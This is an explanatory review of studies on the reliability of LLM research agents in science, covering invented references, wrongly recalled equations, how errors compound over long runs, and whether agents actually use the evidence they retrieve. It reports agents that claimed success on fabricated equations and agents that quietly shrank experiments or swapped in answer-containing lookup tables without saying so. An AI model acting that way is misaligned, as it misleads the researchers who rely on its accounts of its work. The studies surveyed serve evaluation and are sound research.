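*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. It counted an address as invented if it led to no page and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may once have been real.

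Extra searching didn't reliably help. Two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their web addresses on average, compared with 4.8% for eight models that made a single search. Google's agent produced most of the agents' invented addresses, with about 15 per report, or 13.3% of the roughly 113 it gave. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that a model can blend the patterns of several retrieved addresses into a new one, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system. Since every system had search, the comparison doesn't measure how many invented addresses search prevented.

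Checking links after the search made a clearer difference. The same researchers gave three models a short program that tests whether a link works and looks for it in the archive, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the program still classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, and it could not classify between 10% and 20% of each model's links, mostly because websites blocked the check. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing links that the program had just rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

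Human authors and reviewers also miss many invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only failures above the pre-LLM rate. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The rates of invented references in August 2025 were low, from 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science. Most affected papers had only a few. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented references in 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. All but four of those papers had one or two, and the invented titles typically sounded right for the field.

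Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. They found that the steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed, though the timing alone cannot establish this. Agents retrieve papers from this same literature, so a retrieved document may contain something that a model made up.

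A real reference can also fail to support the claim attached to it. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for small research groups, credits Li and colleagues with separating the check that a source exists from the check that it supports the claim. Programs can do most of the first check, but the second requires a person or another model to read the source, which the link checker doesn't do.

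### A materials agent with the wrong equation

An agent can also misuse evidence it already has. In *From Data to Theory*, Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026) built an agent that, without human help, finds an equation for a set of materials data, writes code for it, fits it and judges the result. They ran it with GPT-4 and with GPT-5. In most tasks the model had to recall the equation, and they removed the usual fallback of ready-made formulas so that gaps in its knowledge would show.

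Both versions recalled two textbook laws correctly, one for how grain size affects the strength of a metal and one for how fatigue cracks grow. The harder case was Kuhn's equation, which relates the length of certain chain-like molecules to their energy gap, the energy needed to lift an electron to the next available level:

ΔE = (h²/8mL²)(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N)

N is the number of mobile electrons, L is the length of the chain, h is Planck's constant and m is the mass of the electron. V₀, the gap of an infinitely long chain, is the only parameter the agent fits to the data. From memory, GPT-4 produced (h²/8mL²)N + V₀, which has N instead of N + 1 and omits the factor (1 − 1/N). GPT-5 included N + 1 but also omitted that factor.

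It was hard to tell from the fits that GPT-4's equation was wrong. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 minus the total squared error of the fit divided by the total squared deviation of the data from their average, so a perfect fit scores 1. GPT-4's equation scored 0.9764 and the complete equation scored 0.9770. GPT-5's recalled equation was closer to the truth than GPT-4's but scored lower, at 0.9712.

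GPT-5's incomplete equation could still fit the data because the fitted constant, V₀, absorbed the missing factor, which was nearly the same for every molecule. The data covered molecules with 6 to 16 rings, for which N runs from 26 to 66 and the missing factor only from about 0.96 to 0.98. With the complete equation, V₀ was 1.619 electronvolts. If the data include one molecule of each size, the missing factor averages 0.976, and 1.619 × 0.976 is 1.58, the value the fit returned for the incomplete equation. The remaining discrepancy is at most about 0.024 electronvolts for any molecule, less than the complete equation's typical error of 0.030. In the friction example, the slope of the line absorbed a wrong conversion factor in much the same way.

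A test outside the fitted range would have exposed the mistake. At N = 6, the complete equation and GPT-5's version differ by about 0.23 electronvolts, almost eight times the typical error. Alfred and Sundararaghavan recommend such tests, along with checks against the source and known physics.

The researchers then let the agents take the equation from a paper, which makes for a small comparison of the same models with and without a document. GPT-5's tool extracted a single character from the PDF. The model recognised that this had failed, switched to the web version of the paper and found the complete equation. GPT-4 treated an error message as if it were the content, turned it into code and carried on, and its final equation still lacked the factor (1 − 1/N). The document therefore helped the model that noticed when retrieval had gone wrong. (The fit statistics for GPT-4 in this task need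 some caution. Its equation was the same as the one GPT-5 had recalled, yet the paper gives the two different scores.)

In the last task the agents had to extend Kuhn's equation to molecules under strain, for which the literature has no accepted formula. Both agents produced different equations from run to run, and sometimes none. Alfred and Sundararaghavan classify some of these equations as pure fabrication, including one in which the length of the molecule changed in proportion to the strain under compression but to the square of the strain under tension. The problem is that the agents reported success in every run. The variation alone would not be an error, since there is no known answer and a scientist might welcome several candidates. The study covers only two models and four relationships, and GPT-4 was already old, so it shows how these failures happen but gives little evidence of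 how often.

### What would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that differ in several ways at once. In a direct test, the same models would answer the same scientific questions with and without grounding, and experts would check every claim in the answers.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) tested whether retrieved documents improve medical answers. Eighteen medical experts judged 800 answers from GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents, and made 80,482 annotations. Standard retrieval lowered the answers' factual accuracy by up to 6.0 percentage points and their completeness by up to 5.3. Answers that cited irrelevant passages tended to be less accurate. This suggests that adding documents is not enough to prevent false statements, but both models are dated and neither was running a laboratory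 agent.

A version for scientific agents would need current models, and tools for calculation as well as search. It should include rare facts and some searches that are bound to fail, because a model then has to choose between guessing and abstaining. For each claim, the experts would record whether it was true, whether the cited source existed and whether that source supported it. They would also need to report errors per answer, since an agent with search may write far more and so make more mistakes even if a smaller share of its claims are false. If most of the remaining errors came from missing or irrelevant documents, better retrieval could remove them. Errors on claims that the retrieved evidence plainly contradicted would suggest a fault in the model instead.

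## Do errors spread through a long investigation, or get corrected?

A false claim that stays in an agent's trace can influence every later tool choice and conclusion. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a guide for clinicians, treats this as the main way agents are riskier than chatbots. A chatbot's hallucination is one piece of text that a reader can check, whereas an agent can act on its hallucination and spread the error through queries, code and documents.

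### The compounding calculation

The usual argument for expecting trouble is arithmetic. Suppose an investigation has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that every step succeeds is

P = pⁿ

If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, a 50-step investigation will be free of errors about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, a 20-step investigation will be free of errors only 36% of the time. To complete 50 steps without error nine times out of ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

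*Mozi* applies this reasoning to drug discovery, where each stage uses the previous stage's output. If the model starts by picking a protein variant that plays no part in the disease, the programs that search for molecules to bind it may run for hours without failing, but all their results will be worthless.

The formula treats every error as permanent. To allow for repair, let r be the probability that the agent catches an error and fixes it before it does any harm. A step then does lasting damage with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the formula becomes

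P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

| Investigation | No repair | Half of errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 95% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50 steps at 99% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

An agent that makes more errors at each step but corrects them well can therefore outperform one that makes fewer errors but never corrects them. Much of the disagreement about long investigations is about how large r is.

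The steps are not independent either, because errors in the same run often share a cause. If a model misunderstands the task in 5% of its runs and then gets all 20 steps wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes, each step still succeeds 95% of the time. The whole run also succeeds 95% of the time, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. However, repeating the run may not expose the mistake, since the model can misunderstand the task in the same way again. Related errors also occurred in *SMDD-Bench* (2026), a test of drug design. When a molecule broke a design rule, agents seldom worked out which part of the structure was responsible. They kept testing variants of structures they had already ruled out, and used up their budget confirming the same rule.

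In other respects the formula is too optimistic, because developers may measure p on short, separate tasks, and a model can do worse once its input has grown long. If the success rate per step in the 50-step investigation fell from 99% to 97% halfway through, the overall success rate would drop from 61% to 36%. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates this effect from the spread of errors by scoring tool calls under two conditions. In one, the model sees a correct history of the task so far, so any decline comes from the growing length. In the other, it sees the history it produced, including its mistakes. The gap between the two scores measures how much earlier mistakes damage later calls.

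The same researchers tried to estimate how severe errors were and how often models recovered from them, but found that their scoring rule determined both numbers, whatever the data. A published recovery rate r therefore means little unless readers know what its authors counted as an error and as a repair.

### What agents repair and what they miss

Agents sometimes recover from errors. *MADDIE* (2026) describes a drug discovery system in which one model coordinates several specialised components. In one run, the coordinator could not find the files that an earlier component had produced. It called the evaluation component more than ten times to no effect, then reran the component that makes the files, and the work resumed. An agent in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) did not recover. It had to look up a compound's database number, use the number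 to get the formula, and calculate the percentage of one element. It found a number but kept searching for the same compound and never looked up the formula.

In both cases something was visibly missing. Faults of this kind are covered by the definitions in *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of drug discovery campaigns run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study defines an operational error as a tool interaction that observably fails, for instance because the service is down or the input is malformed. A recovery is a later action that resolves the error and lets the intended operation finish. These definitions are easy to apply, but they leave out tool calls that run normally and answer the wrong question.

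*DrugCoding* (2026) tested programming agents on drug discovery tasks and examined failures in which the agent chose the right sequence of tools but gave them the wrong inputs. In these failures, OpenAI's Codex supplied the wrong molecule or pair of molecules in 494 actions, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 398. A program given the wrong molecule can return a correct value for that molecule, so the agent gets no sign of its mistake.

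A skipped step can be just as hard to notice. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), researchers read 1,834 failed runs on tasks from early drug testing. One task used data from a CRISPR screen, in which short "guide" sequences direct an enzyme to cut particular genes so that scientists can see which genes the cells need to survive. Some guides match several places in the genome, and an analyst should remove them before scoring the genes. The model left them in, so its list of essential genes included many false results from families of similar genes, and the error would carry over to any drug targets chosen from it.

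It is harder to say how often errors survive. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model found explicit errors in 79% of Qwen3-8B's long runs on one test of tool use and 96% on another. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had limited ability to recover by itself. Leading models are far larger, and neither test involved scientific research. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful runs, so many errors do not make a run fail. That figure does not separate errors that the agent corrected from errors that never mattered.

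The most pessimistic evidence comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which analyzes 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most faults entered early. In most runs, the trace already contained evidence that would have prevented the failure if an agent had used it. Agents detected a fault in about a third of the runs, but the system never then removed the bad information. However, the sample includes only failed runs, so it probably leaves out runs in which a system detected and corrected its mistake.

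*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI scientists, also shows that errors often start early in a run. Of 116 traces with errors, 68.1% had the first one at the first tool call. This is partly due to the software's design, in which an agent's first substantive action is usually a tool call.

An agent that notices its mistake may still be unable to undo it, because it has already overwritten a file or filled its history with wrong conclusions. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's history and working environment as it works, so the agent can return to an earlier copy and restart with information about what went wrong. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks, which suggests that some errors persist because agents have no way to return to an earlier state.

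### Correcting a false claim and resuming the run

Reading a trace can show that an agent made a false claim and later gave a wrong answer, but the claim may have had nothing to do with the answer. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, tested the connection by changing the claim. They call their framework Schema. They gave 346 questions about proteins to an agent running Intern-S1-Pro, a large Chinese model for science, and took the 141 runs that ended in failure. The procedure for each run had three steps:

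1. A second model extracted the factual claims from the run and checked them against papers and web pages. When several independent sources refuted a claim, the model recorded it as false, together with a correction.
2. A third model ranked the false claims by their likely effect, replaced one or more of them with the corrections, and left the rest of the text as it was.
3. The software restored the agent's memory to its state just before the edited step. The agent carried on from there and generated all the later steps afresh.

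If the new answer was right, the researchers treated the edited claims as the root cause of the failure. If it was still wrong, the third model tried a different set of claims, repeating this until the run succeeded or it reached the attempt limit.

This is a causal test because the researchers changed the claim while keeping the question and the earlier history the same, so neither can explain why one version fails and the other succeeds. In an ordinary comparison of good and bad runs, a false claim might just be a sign that the question was hard.

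| Type of failure | Runs | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not connect correct evidence to the answer | 68 | 33 | 48.5% |
| Error of fact | 36 | 13 | 36.1% |
| Other wrong answers | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Stuck repeating tool calls | 29 | 12 | 41.4% |
| No answer | 2 | 1 | 50.0% |
| All failures | 141 | 65 | 46.1% |

Correcting something the agent had stated during the investigation could therefore fix almost half of the failures. The most common fault was a reasoning error in which the agent retrieved the correct evidence but failed to connect it to the answer.

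Some of the repairs may have been luck. An agent that regenerates its later steps can get a different answer even if nobody has corrected anything. If a resumed run had a 10% chance of succeeding without any correction, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time. The three-step procedure does not rule this out, because it does not include a comparison in which the same runs are resumed just as often with the false claims left in.

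The difference between errors of fact and failures to connect evidence is also uncertain. With 36 runs in one group and 68 in the other, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +32 percentage points, so there may be no real difference. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to later steps inheriting a false premise and amplifying it. This doesn't fit their experiment very well, because they replaced the premise and regenerated the later steps, so an error that did harm only because later steps inherited it should have been easy to repair. More likely, a model with one wrong fact about a protein also lacks related facts and makes another mistake later.

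The study also doesn't show how often errors spread, because some of the other 205 runs, which ended in correct answers, may have contained false claims that the agent corrected or that did no harm. The 46.1% is the success rate of corrections from outside, not an estimate of r, which concerns mistakes that an agent catches by itself. All of these results come from one model answering questions about proteins.

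A second part of Schema scores the seriousness of false claims. The researchers built a graph of biomedical concepts from test questions and published papers, with links between related concepts, on the view that an error about a well-connected concept will affect more of the reasoning that follows. Each claim gets the weight

w = 1 + log(1 + number of links)

If the logarithm is natural, a concept with 50 links has a weight of 1 + log 51, or about 4.9, and an isolated concept has a weight of 1 + log 1, or 1. A false claim about the first therefore counts almost five times as much as one about the second. The logarithm keeps the most connected concepts from dominating the score, since going from 50 links to 100 adds only about 0.7 to the weight. The weight is then multiplied by 1 for a claim that the evidence refutes, 0.5 for one that nobody can verify and 0 for one that the evidence supports.

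This weight rests on an assumption about how errors spread, since the links come from the literature and not from observing how errors spread during an agent's run. In the repair experiment, in fact, errors about the most common concepts were relatively easy to fix, while errors about rare concepts were almost never fixed. However, each rare concept had fewer than five cases, too few to be reliable.

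Feng and colleagues used the score to compare ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both answered about 59% of 800 protein questions correctly, but their weighted severity scores were 0.362 and 0.268 (lower is better). The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. However, their software by default scores only the runs that end in a wrong answer. If the published figures follow that default, they measure how severe each model's errors were in those runs, not the reasoning behind its correct answers.

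### Experiments that shrink without notice

Some repairs create a new error. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 long runs in which an agent tried to reproduce published experiments from 12 areas of machine learning. The audit looked for "methodological hallucinations", in which the agent departs from the assigned experiment without reporting it and the program still runs.

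Suppose the computer runs out of memory while training on images of 256 by 256 pixels. An agent might shrink them to 64 by 64, a sixteenth of the area, so that the program finishes and produces a plausible accuracy figure. By the usual definition, the agent has recovered from an operational error. But it has tested the method on much less detailed images, and if it doesn't report the change, anyone who compares its figure with the published one will draw the wrong conclusion about the method.

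Yu and colleagues describe other substitutions of this kind. An agent may use less data, stop training early, or replace a failing part of the method with a lookup table that already contains the answers. It may also run the experiment on too small a scale for the method's advantage to appear, and then report that the original claim is false. In that last case, every number can be accurate. These faults spread easily because later analysis and writing start from the numbers, which don't show the change.

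The team's own system, ABE-Ralph, tries to prevent this by writing down the paper's requirements before the work begins, such as the minimum amount of data and the essential parts of the method. When memory runs out, the system may process fewer images at a time but may not change their size. Afterwards it checks whether a method that beat its rivals in the paper still beats them, and whether its score is close to the published one. It also checks whether the code and logs agree with the paper's claims, and whether the code contains the essential parts of the method. The researchers report what they call robust execution in 93% of the 30 runs. They still found five kinds of failure across the runs, so a program that runs to the end should not be taken as proof that the experiment was done properly. All the runs were in machine learning, where an agent can cut down an experiment by changing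 one line of code. An agent working in chemistry would have fewer opportunities to do this unnoticed.

### From a small mistake to a drug decision

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts, and kept going. Mukherjee uses the case to ask what happens when an agent bases its next decision on a wrong answer, which can affect the tools it calls and the evidence it uses. *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* describes a similar risk in the search for new uses of existing drugs. An invented account of how a drug works can lead researchers to design irrelevant experiments, and a high score for a worthless target can draw money away from better ones.

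*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) measured this kind of effect in the biomedical agent Biomni, run by a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The task concerned hERG, a channel in heart cells that companies test early because drugs that block it can disturb the heartbeat. After a prediction tool had scored 2,009 compounds, the agent chose the 402 with the highest scores for measurement. It also sorted all 2,009 into those that needed a laboratory test of the channel and those that could go ahead without one.

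The researchers traced two faults in the tool's predictions through to these decisions. The first never changed the list of 402, and changed the sorting in only one of eight instances. The second changed both decisions in six of eight. The effect depended on how close a compound's score was to the boundary between one decision and the other, because a small numerical error can only change a decision near that boundary. An error can therefore persist through a whole analysis without affecting the outcome, or it can send a compound forward without the test it needed.

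Counting errors may not reveal the change. In a related test that screened 1,024 cells without an agent, the second fault created one false positive each time and happened to correct another error. The number of errors stayed the same, but the set of misclassified cells changed.

False claims can become harder to detect as one model passes them to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked false claims through a chain of models, from their first appearance as plain facts to their inclusion in an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect them fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages, and 23.7% of them were never detected. Running the same checks at each hand-off, instead of only at the end, reduced the share of false claims that survived by 42.2 points but made the output somewhat less coherent. GPT-4o is an old model, and detection may decline less with newer ones,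 but the experiment gives a practical reason to check a claim before later text builds on it.

### Planting errors and following them

Researchers can't tell from the studies of failed runs how many errors agents make without failing, or from the studies of successful runs why the errors did no harm. Planting a known error avoids both problems, because the error is there from the start whether the run fails or succeeds.

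*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) tested whether planted errors spread within single answers. It studied two related chemistry models that often draft a molecule's structure in SMILES, a text notation, while they reason. The researchers corrupted the draft and let the model finish. Where the draft contained only part of the structure, this changed 11.5% of one model's answers and 34.6% of the other's. Corrupting the names of chemical groups in the reasoning had little effect, whereas corrupting the question itself changed between 16% and 78% of answers, depending on the model and test. Most of the errors planted in these partial drafts therefore didn't change the answer, though the reasoning was short and involved no tools or experiments.

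*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) extends the method to agents. The software replaces one important value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as a related drug or another patient's number. The agent receives the result of the altered call and continues. Because the swap happens after the agent has written the call, the agent can discover the error only by noticing that the result doesn't match its request. The error resembles the wrong-molecule calls in the drug discovery tests, except that the experimenter knows exactly where it is.

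The experiment is a limited guide to long investigations in 2026. The models include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, all well behind current ones, and in the main experiment the error always enters at the first call. Of the 33,583 scored traces, 12,673 preserve only the final answer and the number of steps, so they don't show whether or when the agent noticed the error.

A decisive experiment would use current models on investigations of 50 steps or more. Researchers would plant false facts, wrong inputs and unreported cuts to the experiment, early in some runs and late in others. Some of these errors would produce an error message and others would not. Researchers would also resume an equal number of runs from the same points with nothing changed, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. For each planted error, they would record whether the agent noticed it, whether it removed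 everything that depended on it, and whether the final conclusion was wrong. If agents removed most of the errors that produced no message, a laboratory could reasonably let them finish a long investigation and then check the result. If the errors usually reached the conclusion, someone would have to inspect the work at intervals, and the records would show how far apart those inspections could safely be.

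## Does a right answer show that the agent used the evidence?

An agent asked which gene marks a certain type of cell can find the answer by measuring the genes in the data, but it can also recall it from training, rule out the other options or guess. Most tests of scientific agents give a right answer the same score however the agent reached it. That matters when developers use the score to decide how far to trust an agent on a question nobody has answered yet.

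Agents with similar scores can work very differently. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, an LLM judge found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each succeeded on 84% to 89% of their tasks. But Claude averaged 2.5 faulty steps per run, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.4. Two-thirds of Claude's errors involved misusing tools, while 84% of GPT-5.4's were reasoning errors. However, the software found reasoning errors by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", so it missed mistakes that the model never noticed.

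### What agents do with their results

Ríos-García and colleagues conducted the largest study of how agents treat evidence, with 25,000 runs across eight domains. They tested three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In four domains the agent carries out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict the properties of materials, or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, requires a search through many possible routes. In the other three the agent has to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, work out which metal ions are in a solution, or infer the layout of a hidden network of resistors.

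In one of the two scaffolds, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls in one stream of text. In the other, structured tool calling, the calls go through a separate, fixed format. The researchers used only ReAct traces to study reasoning, because these contain explicit reasoning steps. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label about 620 of them using six categories:

- A hypothesis is a candidate explanation that the agent could later revise.
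- A test is any action that seeks information, such as requesting a spectrum.
- Evidence is whatever the tool returns.
- A judgement interprets the evidence.
- An update replaces a hypothesis with a revised one.
- A commitment settles on an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support.

In a second pass, the model drew links between these steps, for instance from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns.

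| Pattern | Meaning | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | The agent never revises a hypothesis | 71% |
| Evidence non-uptake | The agent obtains a result and goes on without using it | 68% |
| Untested claim | The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| Refutation-driven revision | Contrary evidence leads to a new hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent tests | Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

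An agent measuring friction would show evidence non-uptake if it took a reading with the block lifted off the plastic and never referred to that reading again. It would show refutation-driven revision if the reading led it to replace the simple law of friction with one that includes an extra force at zero load.

In one of the published traces, Claude had to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. A tool returned 20 structures with that formula, including the correct one, but the agent then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. In another trace, Claude proposed that the compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the difference to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester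 as its answer.

### Getting the same answer again

If an agent reaches right answers by an unsound route, it may not reach them every time. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore measured pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

The more common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For an agent that solves a task half the time, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%. A developer who reports only pass@5 can make this agent look almost perfect, although a laboratory could not rely on any single run.

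In the two hardest domains, identifying molecules from spectra and identifying ions in solution, pass^k fell below 0.05 within four to six attempts. This steep fall means that agents failed on tasks they had solved at other times, which an average score alone would not reveal. An agent that always solved half of its tasks and never solved the rest would have a pass^k of 0.5 however many attempts it made. Some of the fall may come from the choice of tasks, though, because the researchers drew the tasks from those that agents had solved in 20% to 80% of earlier runs, which excludes any task that an agent always solves.

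In the same experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier run. When the task was to train a program to predict material properties, just one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In the two hardest domains and in synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run, with most of the work already done. Late steps from a failed run sharply reduced success in the two hardest domains, to 12% or less. The researchers conclude that better context cannot make up for how the model reasons.

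### How much the labels can show

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the agents ignored evidence "at least once" in 68% of the tasks. This figure is compatible with agents that use most of their evidence, because a run with many results has many chances to leave one unused. If an agent had a 10% probability of failing to use each result, independently of the others, 69% of runs with 11 results would contain at least one unused result.

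Some unused results are also harmless, because the labelling rules count everything a tool returns as evidence, including a list of files. In these data, a high rate of evidence non-uptake does not go with a low rate of success. Non-uptake was most common, at 82%, in the domains with a known procedure, which include the tasks on which agents did best. It was 60% in the domains that require hypotheses. Claude had the highest success rates and a non-uptake rate of 81%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS. The text of the appendix gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, so the exact rates are uncertain. Claude also made more tool calls, which gave it more results to leave unused.

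The labelling may also have inflated the rate of unused results. A result counts as unused when the labelling model links it to no later step, and the model was instructed to leave out uncertain links. It processed each trace in windows of 20 messages that overlapped by five, so it could miss links between a result and a much later step. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels and links, but they were mostly confirming what the model had marked, so their check is a weaker test of what it had left out. The study gives no rates for human scientists, who also leave some of their results unused.

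Patterns that involve a contradiction are more worrying, because the trace shows that the agent had noticed the problem. In 23% of Claude's traces and 24% of GPT-4o's, the agent neither revised its hypothesis nor proposed an alternative after at least one piece of contrary evidence, as with the isopropyl ester. Untested claims also matter more in tasks that depend on hypotheses, where they appeared in 63% of traces.

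Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the faults to the base model, partly because estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success and the scaffold for only 1.5%. They estimated each model's ability in a domain from its answers to the separate reasoning questions, using the formula

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With only three language models in the study, it is hard to tell reasoning ability from anything else that distinguishes Claude from the other two. The appendix in fact calls this part of the variance "model identity". It includes knowledge as well as reasoning and puts the share at 45.2%.

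The scaffold's share is low partly because the statistical model assumes that each scaffold has the same effect on all three language models. That assumption did not hold for GPT-OSS, which scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calling when building catalyst surfaces, and 0% and 80% respectively when predicting material properties. Formatting is the likely reason, since 41% of its traces contained malformed output. A change of format can therefore determine whether one model succeeds at all, even though it makes little difference on average. GPT-OSS's low rate of non-uptake also comes entirely from the scaffold in which it did worst.

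Any study of traces has a more basic limit, because a model might use a result without mentioning it, or write a sensible analysis that had no influence on its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Science News that it is impossible in general to tell whether a system solves a problem by reasoning or from memory. He and others have found that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach right answers. An experimenter can learn more by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

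### Removing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. The questions come from BAISBench, a test based on published studies. Only 22 of its 193 questions could be decided by calculating one statistic from the supplied files, and the data did not support the official answer for four of those.

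For each remaining question, Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data. In the first, they shuffled the cells and renamed identifiers but left the evidence intact. In the second, they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the relevant gene. In the third, they reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different option. They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. Agents received the same question each time, started from scratch and had no web access.

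Their main measure is evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of runs that meet three conditions:

- The agent answers correctly on the original data.
- When the evidence is missing, it changes its answer or reports that the data cannot decide the question.
- When the evidence points to another option, it chooses that option.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
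|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models running in Claude Code (the first three rows of the table) averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged only 41%. Random variation does not explain the gap, because shuffling the data changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported this in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

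Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. This is partly because it sometimes changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn, without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

Zhang and Li also prove that nobody can tell from a single run whether an answer depends on the data. Two agents could behave identically on the original file, with the same code, written reasoning and answer, even if only one of them would change its answer when the data changed. A judge who sees only the original run has the same information about both agents, so must give them the same score. This holds whether the judge reads the whole trace or checks only the answer.

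Reading the trace helped little. An LLM judge with access to the trace and the official answer scored pairs of runs in which one run followed the reversed data and the other did not. It scored the run that followed the data higher only about 12% of the time.

### The missing marker gene

One of the questions asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. Endothelial cells line blood vessels. For each gene, the statistic is its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 has the largest difference, so the data support it as the answer.

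All 16 runs chose PECAM1 on the original data. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. They reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 appeared to mark the endothelial cells.

| Agent | Runs | Answer with PECAM1 deleted | Answer with values exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, with a report that the data cannot decide | PAX7 |
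| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol | 9 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs answered this question correctly, but only Haiku's three meet all the conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16. GPT-5.6-Terra's two runs in the second row are consistent with a process of elimination. The other options are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent can choose PECAM1 without measuring it. The remaining 11 runs gave the textbook answer whatever the file contained. After the deletion, Opus wrote "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

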